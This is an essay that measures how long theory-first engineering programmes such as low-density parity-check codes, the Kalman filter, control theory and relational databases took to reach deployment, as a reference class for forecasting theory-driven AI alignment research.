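# How long theory-first engineering programmes took to reach deployment

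## What a theory-first programme is and how its delay is measured

A theory-first programme is an engineering effort in which a formal theory, model or proof method comes before the working product and guides its design. Relational databases and public-key cryptography both began as mathematics, before there were products to buy. Such a programme usually faces an empirical rival, an approach to the same task that relies on testing, tuning, rules of thumb or data instead of proof. The rival often already has customers. Theory-first programmes have taken from a few years to about half a century to win customers of their own, and some of that spread comes from differences in how people measure the delay.

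The theory takes different forms in different fields. Software and chip designers may start from a specification, a precise written description of what a system must and must not do. Formal verification is the process of proving mathematically that the system meets its specification, usually with a computer checking the proof. Cryptographers rely on security proofs, arguments that breaking a scheme would require solving a problem mathematicians believe is hard. Communications engineers typically start from a theorem about the best performance any system could reach.

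AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Most of this work is empirical, but some researchers pursue a theory-driven alignment agenda, which first seeks a mathematical account of safe or understandable AI and then methods for real models. Anyone deciding whether to fund or depend on such an agenda has to guess when it might produce something usable, and whether that will be soon enough to matter. These agendas are too new to have a track record, so forecasters have to rely on past cases from elsewhere that they treat as comparable, called a reference class.

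### Four dates and a lag

Each programme has four dates. The statement is the year the core theory or method was first published. The demonstration is the year a working system of realistic size first used the theory. First deployment is the year people outside the research group first relied on such a system, and routine use is the year the method became a normal choice in its field. The lag is the time from statement to first deployment, unless another end point is named.

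Routine use is the least precisely defined of these. Pfleeger (1999), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, describes a 1985 study by Samuel Redwine and William Riddle that set two thresholds for it, uptake by 40 per cent and by 70 per cent of the software community. Pfleeger adds that the percentages should be of the people a technology suits, who may be a small part of the profession and hard to count. The delay also depends heavily on the start and end points chosen, and either of two averages from the same study could be used in a forecast. The technologies took an average of 17 years, with a range of 11 to 23, to get from a formulated concept to being ready to spread, but an average of 7.5 years to get from development to wide availability.

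Programmes also vary in how far they are theory-first. Proofs usually cover an idealised version of a system, so theorists run experiments to see how the real one behaves. Practical inventors read the theorists' journals, and buyers test products whether they came from theory or practice. The history of low-density parity-check codes, a method of correcting transmission errors, includes all of this and an unusually long delay.

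### A worked example: low-density parity-check codes

Noise on a telephone line or radio link flips some of the bits sent across it. The sender can protect a message by adding redundant bits, which slows transmission. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a channel with bandwidth W and signal-to-noise ratio SNR can carry up to W log₂(1 + SNR) bits per second, but no more, with as few errors as one likes. Engineers call this maximum rate the Shannon limit. Shannon also proved that a long code picked at random will very probably come close to it. But decoding such a code by searching for the best match means comparing the received signal with 2ᵏ possible messages, where k is the number of message bits, and for a few hundred bits no computer could ever finish.

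Robert Gallager, then a doctoral student at MIT, looked for codes that a machine could decode. His codes use parity checks, which are rules that a certain group of bits must contain an even number of 1s. In a low-density code, each check covers only a few bits, and each bit belongs to only a few checks. *Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (Gallager, 1962) gives an example with 20 bits and 15 checks, in which every check covers four bits and every bit belongs to three checks. Bit 1 shares one check with bits 2, 3 and 4, another with bits 5, 9 and 13, and the third with bits 6, 12 and 18. If noise flips only bit 1, all three of those checks fail. No other bit has more than one failed check, so the decoder can identify bit 1 as the error and flip it back. When there are several errors, the decoder flips every bit that has more than a set number of failed checks, recomputes the checks and repeats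 the process.

Gallager's better decoder works with probabilities. Suppose the other three bits in a check have probabilities P₁, P₂, P₃ of being 1. The chance that they contain an even number of 1s is ½[1 + (1 − 2P₁)(1 − 2P₂)(1 − 2P₃)], which is also the chance that the remaining bit must be 0 to satisfy the check. The decoder combines these probabilities from a bit's checks with the signal received for that bit, and uses the revised estimate when it updates the bit's neighbours. The work per bit in each round doesn't grow with the length of the code, which made it realistic to consider long codes.

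The mathematics did not cover the whole decoding procedure, because after a few rounds the estimates start to return to where they came from and the calculation counts old evidence as new. David Forney, a coding theorist at MIT, told MIT News that this is like a rumour mill, where hearing the same rumour repeatedly from the same people makes it seem true. Gallager could prove only what he called a "very weak bound" on the decoder's error rate, so the founding paper of this theory-first programme relies partly on simulation. In one test, an IBM 7090 mainframe correctly decoded 974 of 1,000 blocks of 504 bits, each containing 32 errors.

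It also contains figures that explain why nobody rushed to build a decoder. The room-sized mainframe took about a tenth of a second for each round of decoding. In an earlier test with the same kind of code, most of the correctable blocks needed between 9 and 19 rounds. Half of the 504 bits in each block carried the message, so the mainframe's speed works out at roughly 130 to 280 message bits per second.

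*Iterative Decoding of Low-Density Parity Check Codes (A Survey)* dates the completion of Gallager's thesis on these codes to 1960 and its publication to 1963. In *Channel Coding*, a history by two participants in the field, Costello and Forney (2006) write that coding researchers largely forgot the work for more than 30 years. The Codex Corporation, founded in 1962 around different codes, by Gallager and a colleague, never seriously considered using low-density parity-check codes in a product. Costello and Forney find the neglect of the 1960s and 1970s easy to understand, given the hardware, but they find it much harder to explain why it lasted into the mid-1990s. In 1981 Michael Tanner had recast the codes as graphs and pointed out how well the decoder suited parallel chips, but researchers forgot that paper too. Slow computers therefore account for only part of the delay. Gallager also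 told MIT News that he had suspected the codes might not be so good after all.

Turbo codes, a rival to Gallager's codes, ended the neglect of his work. Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented them in 1993. They came within 0.7 decibels of the Shannon limit, and so needed about 17 per cent more signal power than the theoretical minimum. According to MIT News, Berrou and Glavieux had developed them largely through trial and error and had no elegant explanation for their performance. That account is fair but incomplete, because theory also played a part. Costello and Forney trace the idea to Berrou's study of a published decoding algorithm. Researchers trying to explain why turbo codes worked soon arrived at codes like Gallager's. David MacKay at Cambridge showed by simulation that these came close to the limit at practical lengths, and Daniel Spielman at MIT independently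 proved that they could be decoded with effort proportional to their length.

The next application was satellite television. The DVB Project, an industry group that writes broadcasting standards, developed its second-generation satellite system, DVB-S2, in 2003. Morello and Mignone, engineers at the Italian broadcaster RAI, report that the group compared seven proposed codes by computer simulation, requiring that the decoder fit on 14 square millimetres of silicon. The group chose a low-density parity-check code because it did best in this comparison, without a proof that it was superior. Gauntlett, of the BBC's research department, describes a prototype, shown at an Amsterdam trade fair in 2004, that received high-definition television over a satellite link with a capacity of 54 million bits per second. 2004 is therefore a reasonable date for the demonstration, although MacKay's simulations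 of the mid-1990s might count under a more lenient standard.

The European standards body ETSI ratified DVB-S2 in March 2005, and TV Technology's *ETSI Approves DVB-S2 Standard* reported that DirecTV and BSkyB were planning services. *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) lists DVB-S2 as the first standard to adopt the codes. Two German channels began regular high-definition broadcasts using DVB-S2 on 26 October 2005, according to ProSiebenSat.1's *Bavarian Governor Stoiber Launches HDTV in Europe* (2005). That makes 2005 the best-documented year for first deployment, though it may be slightly late, since Digital Fountain sold a related code for sending files over the internet and could have had users earlier.

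Routine use is harder to date. In 2006 Costello and Forney thought that an older family, the Reed–Solomon codes, was probably still the most widely deployed. *Applications of Large Random Matrices in Communications Engineering* (2013) describes low-density parity-check codes as the most widely deployed, but only in passing and without figures, and a text from the National Academies Press agrees. Mobile telephony adopted the codes later. Ericsson, Sony and five other organisations wrote *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016) for a Lisbon meeting of 3GPP, the body that sets mobile standards. It shows that the choice of code for 5G data was still open that October. A year later Gheorghiu (2017), of the chipmaker Qualcomm, listed low-density parity-check codes for the 5G data channel, where they replaced the turbo codes of 4G.

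| Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Gallager's thesis, 1960 | First dated public service, 2005 | 45 |
| Rediscovery, about 1995 | First dated public service, 2005 | about 10 |
| Gallager's thesis, 1960 | "Most widely used" code, 2013 | 53 |
| Gallager's thesis, 1960 | Place in the 5G design, 2017 | 57 |

The lag as defined above is 45 years, or 42 if counted from the 1963 publication. The ten-year figure measures how long the codes took once the hardware could run them and people were paying attention. A forecaster in 1996 would have done well to use it, but one in 1961 could not have, because nothing at the time showed that this ten-year period had yet to begin.

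A delay of 45 years is not typical of coding theory either. Reed–Solomon codes date from the same year as Gallager's thesis, and Costello and Forney identify their first major application as the Voyager space probes of 1977 and their first major commercial one as the compact disc standard of 1980. Andrew Viterbi published a decoding algorithm in 1967 as a tool for proving theorems, and around 1975 the company Linkabit had it on a fairly cheap chip. Gallager's codes, Reed–Solomon codes and Viterbi's algorithm were all theory-first, and much of the difference in their delays came from how much computing each needed.

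### Which programmes get remembered

The seven programmes in the wider comparison come from feedback control, relational databases, expert systems, proof in chips and railways, verified software, public-key cryptography, and cryptography that computes on secret data. Each had a documented rival and left papers, standards or product records that we can use to date its stages. Expert systems are included partly because they lost ground to statistical learning, and a list without disappointments would be useless for forecasting.

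Those conditions still favour programmes that succeeded. A programme that reached the market leaves standards, press releases and memoirs by its pioneers, while one that was never deployed may leave only a few papers and no date for anything after the statement. Coding theory has several of the second kind, which outsiders seldom hear about. In the late 1970s Valerii Goppa introduced codes built from algebraic geometry, and other mathematicians later showed that some of them beat a famous benchmark for error-correcting power, but Costello and Forney could report no practical application by 2006. Even first deployment does not guarantee wide use. Sequential decoding, a search method from the 1950s, flew on the Pioneer 9 probe in 1968, so by the definitions above it counts as deployed after roughly a decade. It never caught on, because Viterbi's algorithm had become the more attractive choice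 by the time electronics could support sequential decoding properly.

Goppa's codes are a censored case, meaning a programme that had not reached deployment when someone last looked, so only a lower bound on its lag is known. Counting from his 1977 paper, the bound in 2006 was 29 years. Leaving such cases out makes success look more likely than it was. It also makes the typical lag look shorter, because the slowest programmes are the most likely to be unfinished. Some bias makes the lag look longer instead, because a theory that went unused for decades and then became widespread in television makes a better story than one that went into a chip within eight years, and writers repeat it more often. Treating every unfinished programme as a failure would also be a mistake. Gallager's codes were later deployed, but in 1990 they were still a censored case with a lower bound of 30 years, and few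 people expected them to be used.

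## Feedback control: from stability theory to flight computers

It took decades for machines to be able to run Gallager's codes. Engineers, by contrast, used the steam-engine governor for about 80 years before anyone worked out mathematically why it sometimes worked badly. A governor is a feedback device, which measures a machine's behaviour and uses the measurement to correct it. In James Watt's version, the engine spins a pair of weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows, they drop and let in more steam. Bissell, in *A History of Automatic Control*, dates its first use to the end of the 1780s, after Watt's partner Matthew Boulton saw a similar device on the millstones of a London flour mill. Competitors copied it in 1793, and within ten years it had spread throughout England.

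Feedback can also make a machine less steady. The valve and the engine both take time to respond, so a correction for high speed may take effect after the speed has already fallen and push it down further. If each swing is larger than the last, the system is unstable. Users of governors complained of "hunting", in which the engine surged and slowed without settling. Inventors responded with springs, gears and new linkages, but Bissell finds that few engineers analysed the motion even at the end of the nineteenth century. Governors sold widely without this analysis, with more than 75,000 installed in England by 1868, according to the University of Illinois' *Feedback Control* lecture slides.

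### Maxwell's condition

That year the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published the first general analysis, prompted by an electrical experiment that needed a coil to turn at constant speed. Maxwell, in *On Governors*, treated a small disturbance as a sum of terms of the form eᵃᵗ cos(bt + β), where t is time. A term dies away if a is negative and grows if a is positive, so the machine is stable only if a is negative in every term. For a governor built by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin, this requirement becomes

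(F/M + Y/B) × Y/B > G/B

M and B are the inertias of the machine and of the governor's moving part. F measures how strongly the governor reacts to excess speed, G how much braking each unit of its movement adds, and Y the friction that damps the movement. If M, B, F and Y are all 1, the governor is stable as long as G is below 2. Halving Y cuts that limit to 0.75.

Jenkin already knew from experience that increasing the regulating power made the governor respond faster, until it began a "dancing motion". The formula let an engineer calculate how much regulating power would cause this. It also showed that raising Y would help, and Maxwell recommended doing so by hanging a weight in a thick liquid.

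Maxwell could solve the problem completely only for fairly simple machines. Edward Routh found the general condition in work that won a Cambridge prize in 1877. The mathematician Adolf Hurwitz found it again in the 1890s for Aurel Stodola, a Zurich engineer studying a water turbine too complicated for Maxwell's formula. Stodola is an early example of an engineer seeking out the theory for a real machine, 25 years after Maxwell's paper. Bissell reports that the stability analyses were still not widely known in the mid-1930s, when airlines were flying long distances on Sperry autopilots. Elmer Sperry and his son Lawrence had relied on an intuitive feel for how an aircraft behaves when they designed the ancestor of those autopilots, which they demonstrated in Paris in 1914.

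In 1922 Nicolas Minorsky published a theoretical analysis of ship steering that recommended combining three corrections: one proportional to the present error, one to the error accumulated over time (its integral), and one to how fast the error is changing (its derivative). Few engineers read it, but by the end of the 1930s manufacturers were selling factory controllers that combined the same three terms. Engineers now call this PID control, and almost everything control theorists later proposed had to compete with it in practice.

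### Telephone amplifiers

Telephone engineers encountered instability in electronic amplifiers. Long-distance lines needed many amplifiers, each of which distorted speech a little. In August 1927, Harold Black of Bell Labs realised that subtracting part of an amplifier's output from its input would reduce the distortion, though it would also reduce the amplification. Such a circuit can also start to oscillate by itself, and Black asked a colleague, Harry Nyquist, to work out when this would happen.

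In 1932 Nyquist published a test for whether a feedback amplifier will be stable. An engineer opens the feedback loop, sends a pure tone around it, and records how strong the tone is when it returns and how far it has slipped out of step. Each result is plotted as a point on a chart, with strength as the distance from the centre and slippage as the angle. Repeating the measurement at every frequency traces a curve. If the amplifier is stable with the loop open, it will be stable with the loop closed as long as the curve does not encircle the point 1, which represents a tone that returns exactly as it left. The test uses measurements, so the engineer doesn't need equations for the amplifier. It also shows how close a stable system is to instability. Hendrik Bode, also at Bell Labs, introduced the terms gain margin, for how far the amplification around the loop can change before the system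 becomes unstable, and phase margin, for how much extra slippage it can tolerate.

This theory solved a problem its users already had, but it still took most of a decade to spread from feedback amplifiers to servomechanisms, the powered devices that move a gun or a rudder to a commanded position. Harold Hazen of MIT wrote an influential paper on servomechanisms in 1934. According to Bissell, Hazen seems to have known of Nyquist's work but not to have seen that a servomechanism and a feedback amplifier pose almost the same problem. Engineers from the two fields combined their methods during the Second World War, when they had to automate anti-aircraft guns that could otherwise need up to 14 operators.

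### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter was more clearly a theory-first programme. Steering a vehicle requires knowing where it is, and every instrument reading contains some error. During the war Norbert Wiener had worked out the best way to extract a signal from noise, but the mathematics writer Cipra points out that his method applied only to systems whose dynamics stay constant. The dynamics of a missile or spacecraft change during flight. In 1960 Rudolf Kalman, at a research institute in Baltimore, published a method without that restriction.

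The filter stores a best estimate and a variance, which is the square of the typical error. It then repeats two steps. It predicts by carrying the estimate forward using the equations of motion and increasing the variance to allow for whatever those equations leave out. It updates by moving the prediction part of the way towards the next measurement. If the prediction has variance P and the measurement has variance R, the filter moves the prediction a fraction K = P/(P + R) of the way, and the new variance is (1 − K)P.

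Suppose a vehicle is travelling along a track at about 10 km a minute, and the filter estimates its position as 100 km with a typical error of 2 km, a variance of 4. The predicted position a minute later is 110 km. Uncertainty about the speed adds 5 to the variance, raising it to 9, a typical error of 3 km. An instrument with a typical error of 4 km, a variance of 16, then gives a reading of 116 km. K is 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36, so the new estimate is 110 + 0.36 × 6 = 112.16 km. The variance falls to 0.64 × 9 = 5.76, a typical error of 2.4 km, which is smaller than that of either the prediction or the instrument alone.

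After that, the filter can discard the reading. Later updates take no more computation than the first, and because the variances do not depend on the readings, engineers can often compute them before the journey starts.

Kalman's proof that the estimate is the best possible assumes a linear system, in which doubling a deviation doubles its effects, but motion under gravity isn't linear. Stanley Schmidt, at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, had to work out how to navigate to the Moon. NASA quotes his son as saying that the team had no mathematical solution until Schmidt invited Kalman to give a lecture. Smith, Schmidt and McGee (1962), in *Application of Statistical Filter Theory to the Optimal Estimation of Position*, calculated a reference path to the Moon and back and tracked only small deviations from it, for which the equations are nearly linear. They described the spacecraft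 with six numbers, three for position and three for velocity, and used angles that a crew could measure with optical instruments. Kalman's guarantee no longer strictly held under this approximation, so the team relied on computer simulation to show that the method would still work, much as Gallager had done with decoding.

Hoag (1976), in *The History of Apollo On-Board Guidance, Navigation, and Control*, credits Richard Battin of the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, which built the Apollo guidance system, with a method for processing measurements one at a time. Battin devised it during a study that NASA began funding in February 1961. The flight computer had only 2,048 words of erasable memory. A chapter on Apollo in AGARD's *Theory and Applications of Kalman Filtering* (1970), a NATO textbook, explains that the software treated each measurement as a single number so that it never had to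 invert a matrix. In lunar orbit the filter tracked nine numbers instead of six, because it also estimated the position of the landmark the crew was sighting.

The best-documented first deployment is Apollo 8 in December 1968, eight years after Kalman's paper. *Application of Kalman Filtering Techniques to the Apollo Program* (Battin and Levine, 1970) describes ground tracking as the primary system on that flight, with on-board navigation used to confirm a safe path and to bring the crew home if they lost contact with Earth. The first deployment may have been earlier, since Cipra lists the Ranger and Mariner probes among the filter's users. The last Ranger flew in 1965, which would make the lag five years or less. The 1962 simulation counts as the demonstration only under a lenient standard. Routine use in aerospace dates from about 1970, when AGARD judged the field mature enough for a textbook,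 whose examples include the C-5 military transport.

### Why this lag was so short

Unlike Gallager's decoder, Kalman's filter needed very little computing for what it did, partly by design. According to the AGARD textbook, Kalman and the mathematician Richard Bucy recast Wiener's problem in a form that suited digital computers, and had the computer do work that earlier theorists had tried to do with algebra.

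Besides cheap computing, the filter needed a customer that already had a problem existing methods were not solving. Bucy told Cipra that "no one was very interested in the papers originally". Schmidt was looking for a navigation method before he learned of Kalman's. In May 1961 President Kennedy set the deadline for a Moon landing, and in August NASA gave the MIT laboratory the first major Apollo contract. According to SpaceRef's obituary of Schmidt, other electrical engineers had rejected Kalman's work, but Schmidt's team had a practical application by the summer after he read the paper.

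Several people were converging on the same idea. Peter Swerling of the RAND Corporation described a similar procedure in 1958, and Battin had a version by 1961. If Kalman had never published, Apollo would probably have flown with something much like the Kalman filter. The eight-year lag therefore reflects the demand for such a method as much as the quality of the theory.

The engineers could also introduce the filter without making the mission depend on it. Apollo 8 had ground tracking, and for Apollo 11 radar stations on Earth separately checked the lunar module's position. The ground program was itself having problems about nine months before the launch, and the engineer William Lear wrote a new Kalman filter for it. The new filter got its final check the day before the astronauts left.

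### Optimal controllers with no safety margin

The filter only produces estimates, so theorists paired it with an optimal regulator, which chooses the control action that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared effort. The combination is called LQG control, after its linear, quadratic and Gaussian assumptions. In theory it was the best possible controller. A regulator that can measure everything directly also has guaranteed safety margins, including a gain margin of 6 decibels, which means the system stays stable even if an actuator responds twice as strongly as the designer assumed. Nobody had established whether any such guarantee still held when the regulator had to rely on a filter's estimates.

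The abstract of Doyle's *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978) reads, in full, "There are none." The paper proves this with a counterexample that has just two state variables. The system becomes unstable once the actuator is stronger than assumed by a fraction 1/(fd), where f = 2 + √(4 + q), d = 2 + √(4 + σ), q is the weight the designer puts on errors, and σ is the intensity of the random disturbances in the model. Increasing q to get tighter control therefore makes the controller more fragile. With q and σ both equal to 1, an actuator 5.6 per cent too strong destabilises the system, and with both at 100, the limit is 0.7 per cent.

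The optimality proof was correct, but it applied to the model, and no real actuator matches its model to within 0.7 per cent. Doyle, who was working for the controls manufacturer Honeywell, concluded that LQG designers would have to test the margins of each design, as users of the older methods already did. His result was one reason theorists turned to robust control, which George Zames and others developed from 1981. A robust controller is proven to keep every system in a family stable, so the proof covers the real system if it belongs to that family. Engineers still have to decide from data or experience how large the family should be.

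### Methods that engineers used before the theory was ready

Adaptive controllers adjust their own settings as they run. The third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, carried one from its first flight in December 1961. The controller raised its gain until it detected a slight oscillation and then backed off. On 15 November 1967 the aircraft drifted off its heading at high altitude and went into a spin. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the aircraft then began to pitch violently up and down. The adaptive system failed to reduce its gain, and the oscillation continued until the aircraft broke up, killing Adams. General proofs that adaptive controllers would be stable came only around 1980, but the missing theory is at most part of the explanation, because an electrical disturbance and confusion over a cockpit instrument had contributed to the original drift.

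Model predictive control fared much better. At each step the controller uses a model of the plant to plan a series of adjustments over, say, the next hour, keeping within limits such as a maximum temperature. It carries out only the first adjustment, takes new measurements and plans again. Shell engineers were using a version in 1973. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) says the method has been a standard in various industries since the 1980s.

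Early users of model predictive control had no proof that it was stable. Each plan looks only a limited distance ahead, so a series of individually optimal plans can still make the system unstable. Around 1990, theorists found conditions that rule this out. One is to require every plan to end exactly at the target. At the next step, the controller could follow the rest of the old plan and then stay at the target, which would cost less than the old plan by the cost of the step already taken. The best new plan can't be worse than that, so the cost keeps falling until the process settles. The argument assumes an accurate model and no disturbances.

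Refineries could use predictive control without the proof because their processes are slow and the older controllers stayed in place. The predictive controller typically sets targets for PID loops, and operators can switch it off and run the plant on those loops alone. Predictive control also made money. The IEEE Control Systems Society regards PID's main impact as technical, and finds that a significant economic gain usually requires adding advanced control to it.

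| Method | First use | Theory | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine governor | Late 1780s | 1868 | Use, by about 80 years |
| Feedback amplifier | 1927 (invention) | 1932 | Invention, by 5 years |
| Kalman filter | 1968, perhaps by 1965 | 1960 | Theory, by 5 to 8 years |
| Adaptive flight control | 1961 | About 1980 | Use, by about 19 years |
| Model predictive control | 1973 | About 1990 | Use, by about 17 years |

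LQG and robust control also began as theory, but their first deployments are harder to date.

### What practitioners use now

PID control is still by far the most common method. *The people behind feedback and machines* (2026), a review of the past century of control and robotics, reports that it is used in the overwhelming majority of basic control loops in the process industries, although some of its evidence comes from a 2002 paper. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society, PID has succeeded because the controllers work reasonably well in most applications, generally need no model of the process and are easy to tune.

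The industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control asked respondents to rate the impact of control methods, and PID came top (IFAC 2019). About two-thirds thought that model predictive control had had a high impact, and the figures were similar for system identification (building models from data) and for estimation and filtering, the category that includes Kalman's work. Only about a quarter gave that rating to robust, nonlinear or adaptive control, which the federation calls "crown jewels of control theory". On this evidence, robust control, which was meant to repair LQG, has had less practical effect than model predictive control, which refineries adopted without a stability proof.

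These are opinions about impact, not counts of installations, and they probably understate theory's indirect contribution. An engineer who checks the gain margin of a PID loop uses Nyquist's and Bode's work, but may not think of it as advanced control. In the 1980s, academic researchers also developed a method for PID controllers to tune themselves, so theorists helped improve the empirical rival to their own methods. Skogestad (2023) disputes the view that model predictive control can solve every control problem, and defends the simpler arrangements of standard elements that are common in industry but that some academics regard as outdated and ad hoc.

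## Relational databases: a mathematical model against working products

Relational databases eventually replaced most of their rivals, whereas control theorists never displaced the PID controller. Edgar Codd, a mathematician at IBM, published the theory behind relational databases in 1970, when IBM was already selling a database that worked on quite different principles. Customers could buy a relational product about nine years later. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme has taken Codd's theory as its model.

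### Following links from record to record

A database management system is software that stores an organisation's records and lets many programs share them. Disk drives made such systems practical in the 1960s, because a program could go straight to a record instead of reading through a tape. Charles Bachman designed one of the earliest, the Integrated Data Store, at General Electric between 1961 and 1964. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) dates IBM's product, IMS, to 1968 and traces it partly to software for the Apollo programme. IMS arranged records in trees, with each record below a parent. In 1971 the industry group CODASYL published a standard, based largely on Bachman's ideas, that allowed more complicated networks of links.

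The basic unit of Bachman's design was a "set", which linked an owner record, such as a department, to its members, such as the department's employees. A program could move from the owner to its members, from one member to the next, or from a member back to the owner. In *The Programmer as Navigator*, Bachman (1973) listed seven ways of reaching a record and described how a programmer could combine them to choose a path through the data. He presented this as a liberation from tape. It could also be fast, because the system could store a department and its employees on the same disk page, the block of data that the machine reads in one go.

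The drawback was that each program depended on the links it followed. In *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks*, Codd described a company that records its parts, its projects and the quantity of each part that each project needs, and set out five reasonable ways to arrange these records in trees. A program that lists the parts for one project, if written for one arrangement, fails on at least three of the other four. Programs could also fail when someone changed the order of the stored records or removed an index, a lookup table that speeds up searches.

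### Data as relations

Codd proposed that users should see only relations, in the mathematical sense. Given sets S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ, a relation is a set of rows (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) in which a₁ comes from S₁, a₂ from S₂, and so on. A relation can be conveniently written as a table. Because a relation is a set, no two rows are identical and their order has no meaning. One table refers to another by containing the same values, not through links.

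Michael Stonebraker, who later built one of the first relational systems, gives a small example in EnterpriseDB's *Those Who Forget the Past Are Doomed to Repeat It* (2019). A company has two tables:

- Employee (name, salary, birthdate, dname)
- Department (dname, floor, budget)

The department name, dname, is the primary key of the Department table, meaning that it identifies each row uniquely. In the Employee table it is a foreign key, a value that identifies a row in another table. Suppose someone wants the names of all employees who work on the first floor. With linked records, the programmer has to write out the route:

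1. Fetch the first department record and check its floor.
2. If the floor is 1, follow the link to the department's first employee and print the name.
3. Follow the link to the next employee, and continue until there are no more in that department.
4. Move to the next department and start again.

In Codd's model, the answer is simply another set:

{n : (n, s, b, d) ∈ Employee and (d, 1, g) ∈ Department, for some s, b, d, g}

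In SQL, the query language that IBM researchers later developed, this becomes:

```
SELECT Employee.name
FROM Department, Employee
WHERE Employee.dname = Department.dname
AND Department.floor = 1
```

The SQL query doesn't specify where to start or which links to follow. If the company later stores employees by age to speed up some other search, the links from departments to employees disappear and the first program fails. The SQL query still works, though it may take longer. Codd called this data independence. Stonebraker recalls Codd saying that he was partly inspired by programmer friends at IBM, who had to throw away their code whenever the structure of the data changed.

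### The 1974 debate

The machine now had to find its own route to the data, and Codd stated in his paper that he would not discuss how to build such a system. Defenders of existing products argued that software could never choose routes as efficiently as a programmer who knew the data.

Codd and Bachman debated the relational and network approaches at a workshop in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in May 1974. Altshuler, Rustin and Plagman's *Proceedings of 1974 ACM-SIGMOD Workshop on Data Description, Access and Control* lists papers from both sides. One of them, Date and Codd's *The relational and network approaches*, compares what an application programmer has to do under each approach. Stonebraker, who was there, remembers two questions: whether programmers should use a high-level language that does not specify the route to the data, and whether tables were a better structure than trees or networks.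 The first question depended largely on speed, and the debate could not settle it because researchers had only just begun building the systems that might provide evidence.

IBM also had commercial reasons to resist the relational model, because it had invested heavily in IMS, which was reliable and profitable. According to the National Research Council, once outside researchers showed interest in Codd's paper, IBM declared IMS its sole strategic product. Codd's colleagues could then criticise his work as contrary to company goals, and the public debate brought more such criticism.

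### System R, Ingres and the query optimiser

Two groups set out to show that a relational system could work. At IBM's San Jose laboratory, the System R team wrote a quick prototype in 1974 and 1975, abandoned its code, then built a full multi-user version, which IBM tried out in 1978 and 1979. At the University of California, Berkeley, Stonebraker and Eugene Wong began Ingres in 1973 and had a first version running in 1974. The demonstration date is 1974 if a rough prototype counts, but 1978 is safer for a system of realistic size.

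System R's answer to the speed objection was a query optimiser, a program that works out several possible routes, or plans, and chooses the one it predicts will cost least. Selinger, Astrahan and colleagues, in *Access Path Selection in a Relational Database Management System*, published in 1979, define the cost as

pages fetched + W × records retrieved

where W is an adjustable weight that allows for processor time. The optimiser makes its predictions from stored statistics, such as the number of rows in a table, the pages they fill and the number of different values in an index. If an index contains 100 different department names, the optimiser assumes that each department has a hundredth of the employees. Where it has no statistics, it uses rules of thumb. It assumes that a tenth of the rows will match a condition such as "floor = 1", and a third will match some "greater than" conditions.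 Selinger and colleagues admit that the second figure has no particular significance. The mathematics guaranteed that every plan would give the same answer, but choosing a fast one depended on rough estimates.

Suppose the company has 10,000 employees on 500 pages and 100 departments on 5 pages. It stores employees in order of department, with a 50-page index of their department names. The optimiser expects a tenth of the departments, 10 in all, to be on the first floor. Counting only the pages fetched, two of its possible plans are:

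| Plan | Steps | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Departments first | Read all 5 department pages, then use the index to fetch the employees of 10 departments, at (50 + 500)/100 = 5.5 pages each | 5 + 10 × 5.5 = 60 pages |
| Employees first | Read all 500 employee pages, then look up each employee's department, at 2 pages each | 500 + 10,000 × 2 = 20,500 pages |

The optimiser starts with the departments. A programmer could hardly do much better by hand, because the 1,000 employees on that floor are stored together on 50 pages. If the company re-sorts its employees by age, those 1,000 are scattered across the disk, and almost every one may need its own page fetch. The same plan then fetches 5 + 10 × (50 + 10,000)/100 = 1,010 pages, which is slower, but nobody has to rewrite the query.

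The 20,500 figure is too high, since a real machine would keep the five department pages in memory and fetch little more than 500 pages in total. The optimiser would still have made the right choice. In preliminary tests, Selinger and colleagues likewise found that the predicted costs were often inaccurate, but that the optimiser picked the plan with the lowest actual cost in a large majority of cases.

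Queries on many tables posed another problem, because the number of plans grows very quickly. Eight tables can be combined in 8! = 40,320 different orders. But once the machine has combined three tables, the best way to add a fourth does not depend on the order in which it combined the first three. The optimiser therefore needs to keep only the best plans for each group of tables, and eight tables form at most 2⁸ = 256 groups. It keeps a few plans per group because results that are already sorted can save work later. Choosing a plan for eight tables took a few seconds on a mainframe of the time. For two tables, it took about as much work as 5 to 20 database retrievals, and a program that ran many times had to do this only once.

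Ingres split a query on several tables into simpler queries and chose each next step as it ran. Neither system fully overcame the objection about speed. Selinger and colleagues concluded that performance could be comparable to the existing languages', but their tests compared System R's plans with one another, not with IMS. According to The Register's *Codd almighty! How IBM cracked System R* (2013), testers found System R slow, although it made databases easier to design, load and change. In 1981 the System R team wrote that users would have to weigh a "performance degradation" against the benefits. The optimiser made the slowdown small enough for many customers to accept.

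Stonebraker thought in 2019 that experts can still beat an optimiser but most programmers cannot. He has a stake in this because he founded a company to sell Ingres, but he also points out that most SQL products let an expert steer the optimiser with hints.

### From prototypes to products

Larry Ellison learned about SQL from the publications of IBM's System R team, and his company, later named Oracle, sold a compatible product before IBM did. The usual date for its launch is 1979, although Haigh's history of database systems, *A Veritable Bucket of Facts*, puts it in 1980. IBM followed with SQL/DS in 1981, or 1980 according to the National Research Council, and with DB2 in 1983.

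The lag was nine years if first deployment is dated to 1979. It might have been shorter, because Berkeley gave Ingres to a small group of outside users during the 1970s and eventually distributed about 1,000 copies. Many recipients were experimenting with the code, but if any depended on it for their daily work, first deployment came a few years earlier.

The National Research Council argues that relational databases would have reached the market later without Ingres, which had government funding and gave the idea credibility inside IBM. The Council wrote its account to illustrate the value of such funding for research, so it may overstate Ingres's importance. Oracle began from IBM's published work, which suggests that a competitor would have appeared anyway. But Ingres did spread widely through its public code and former staff, one of whom co-founded the database company Sybase.

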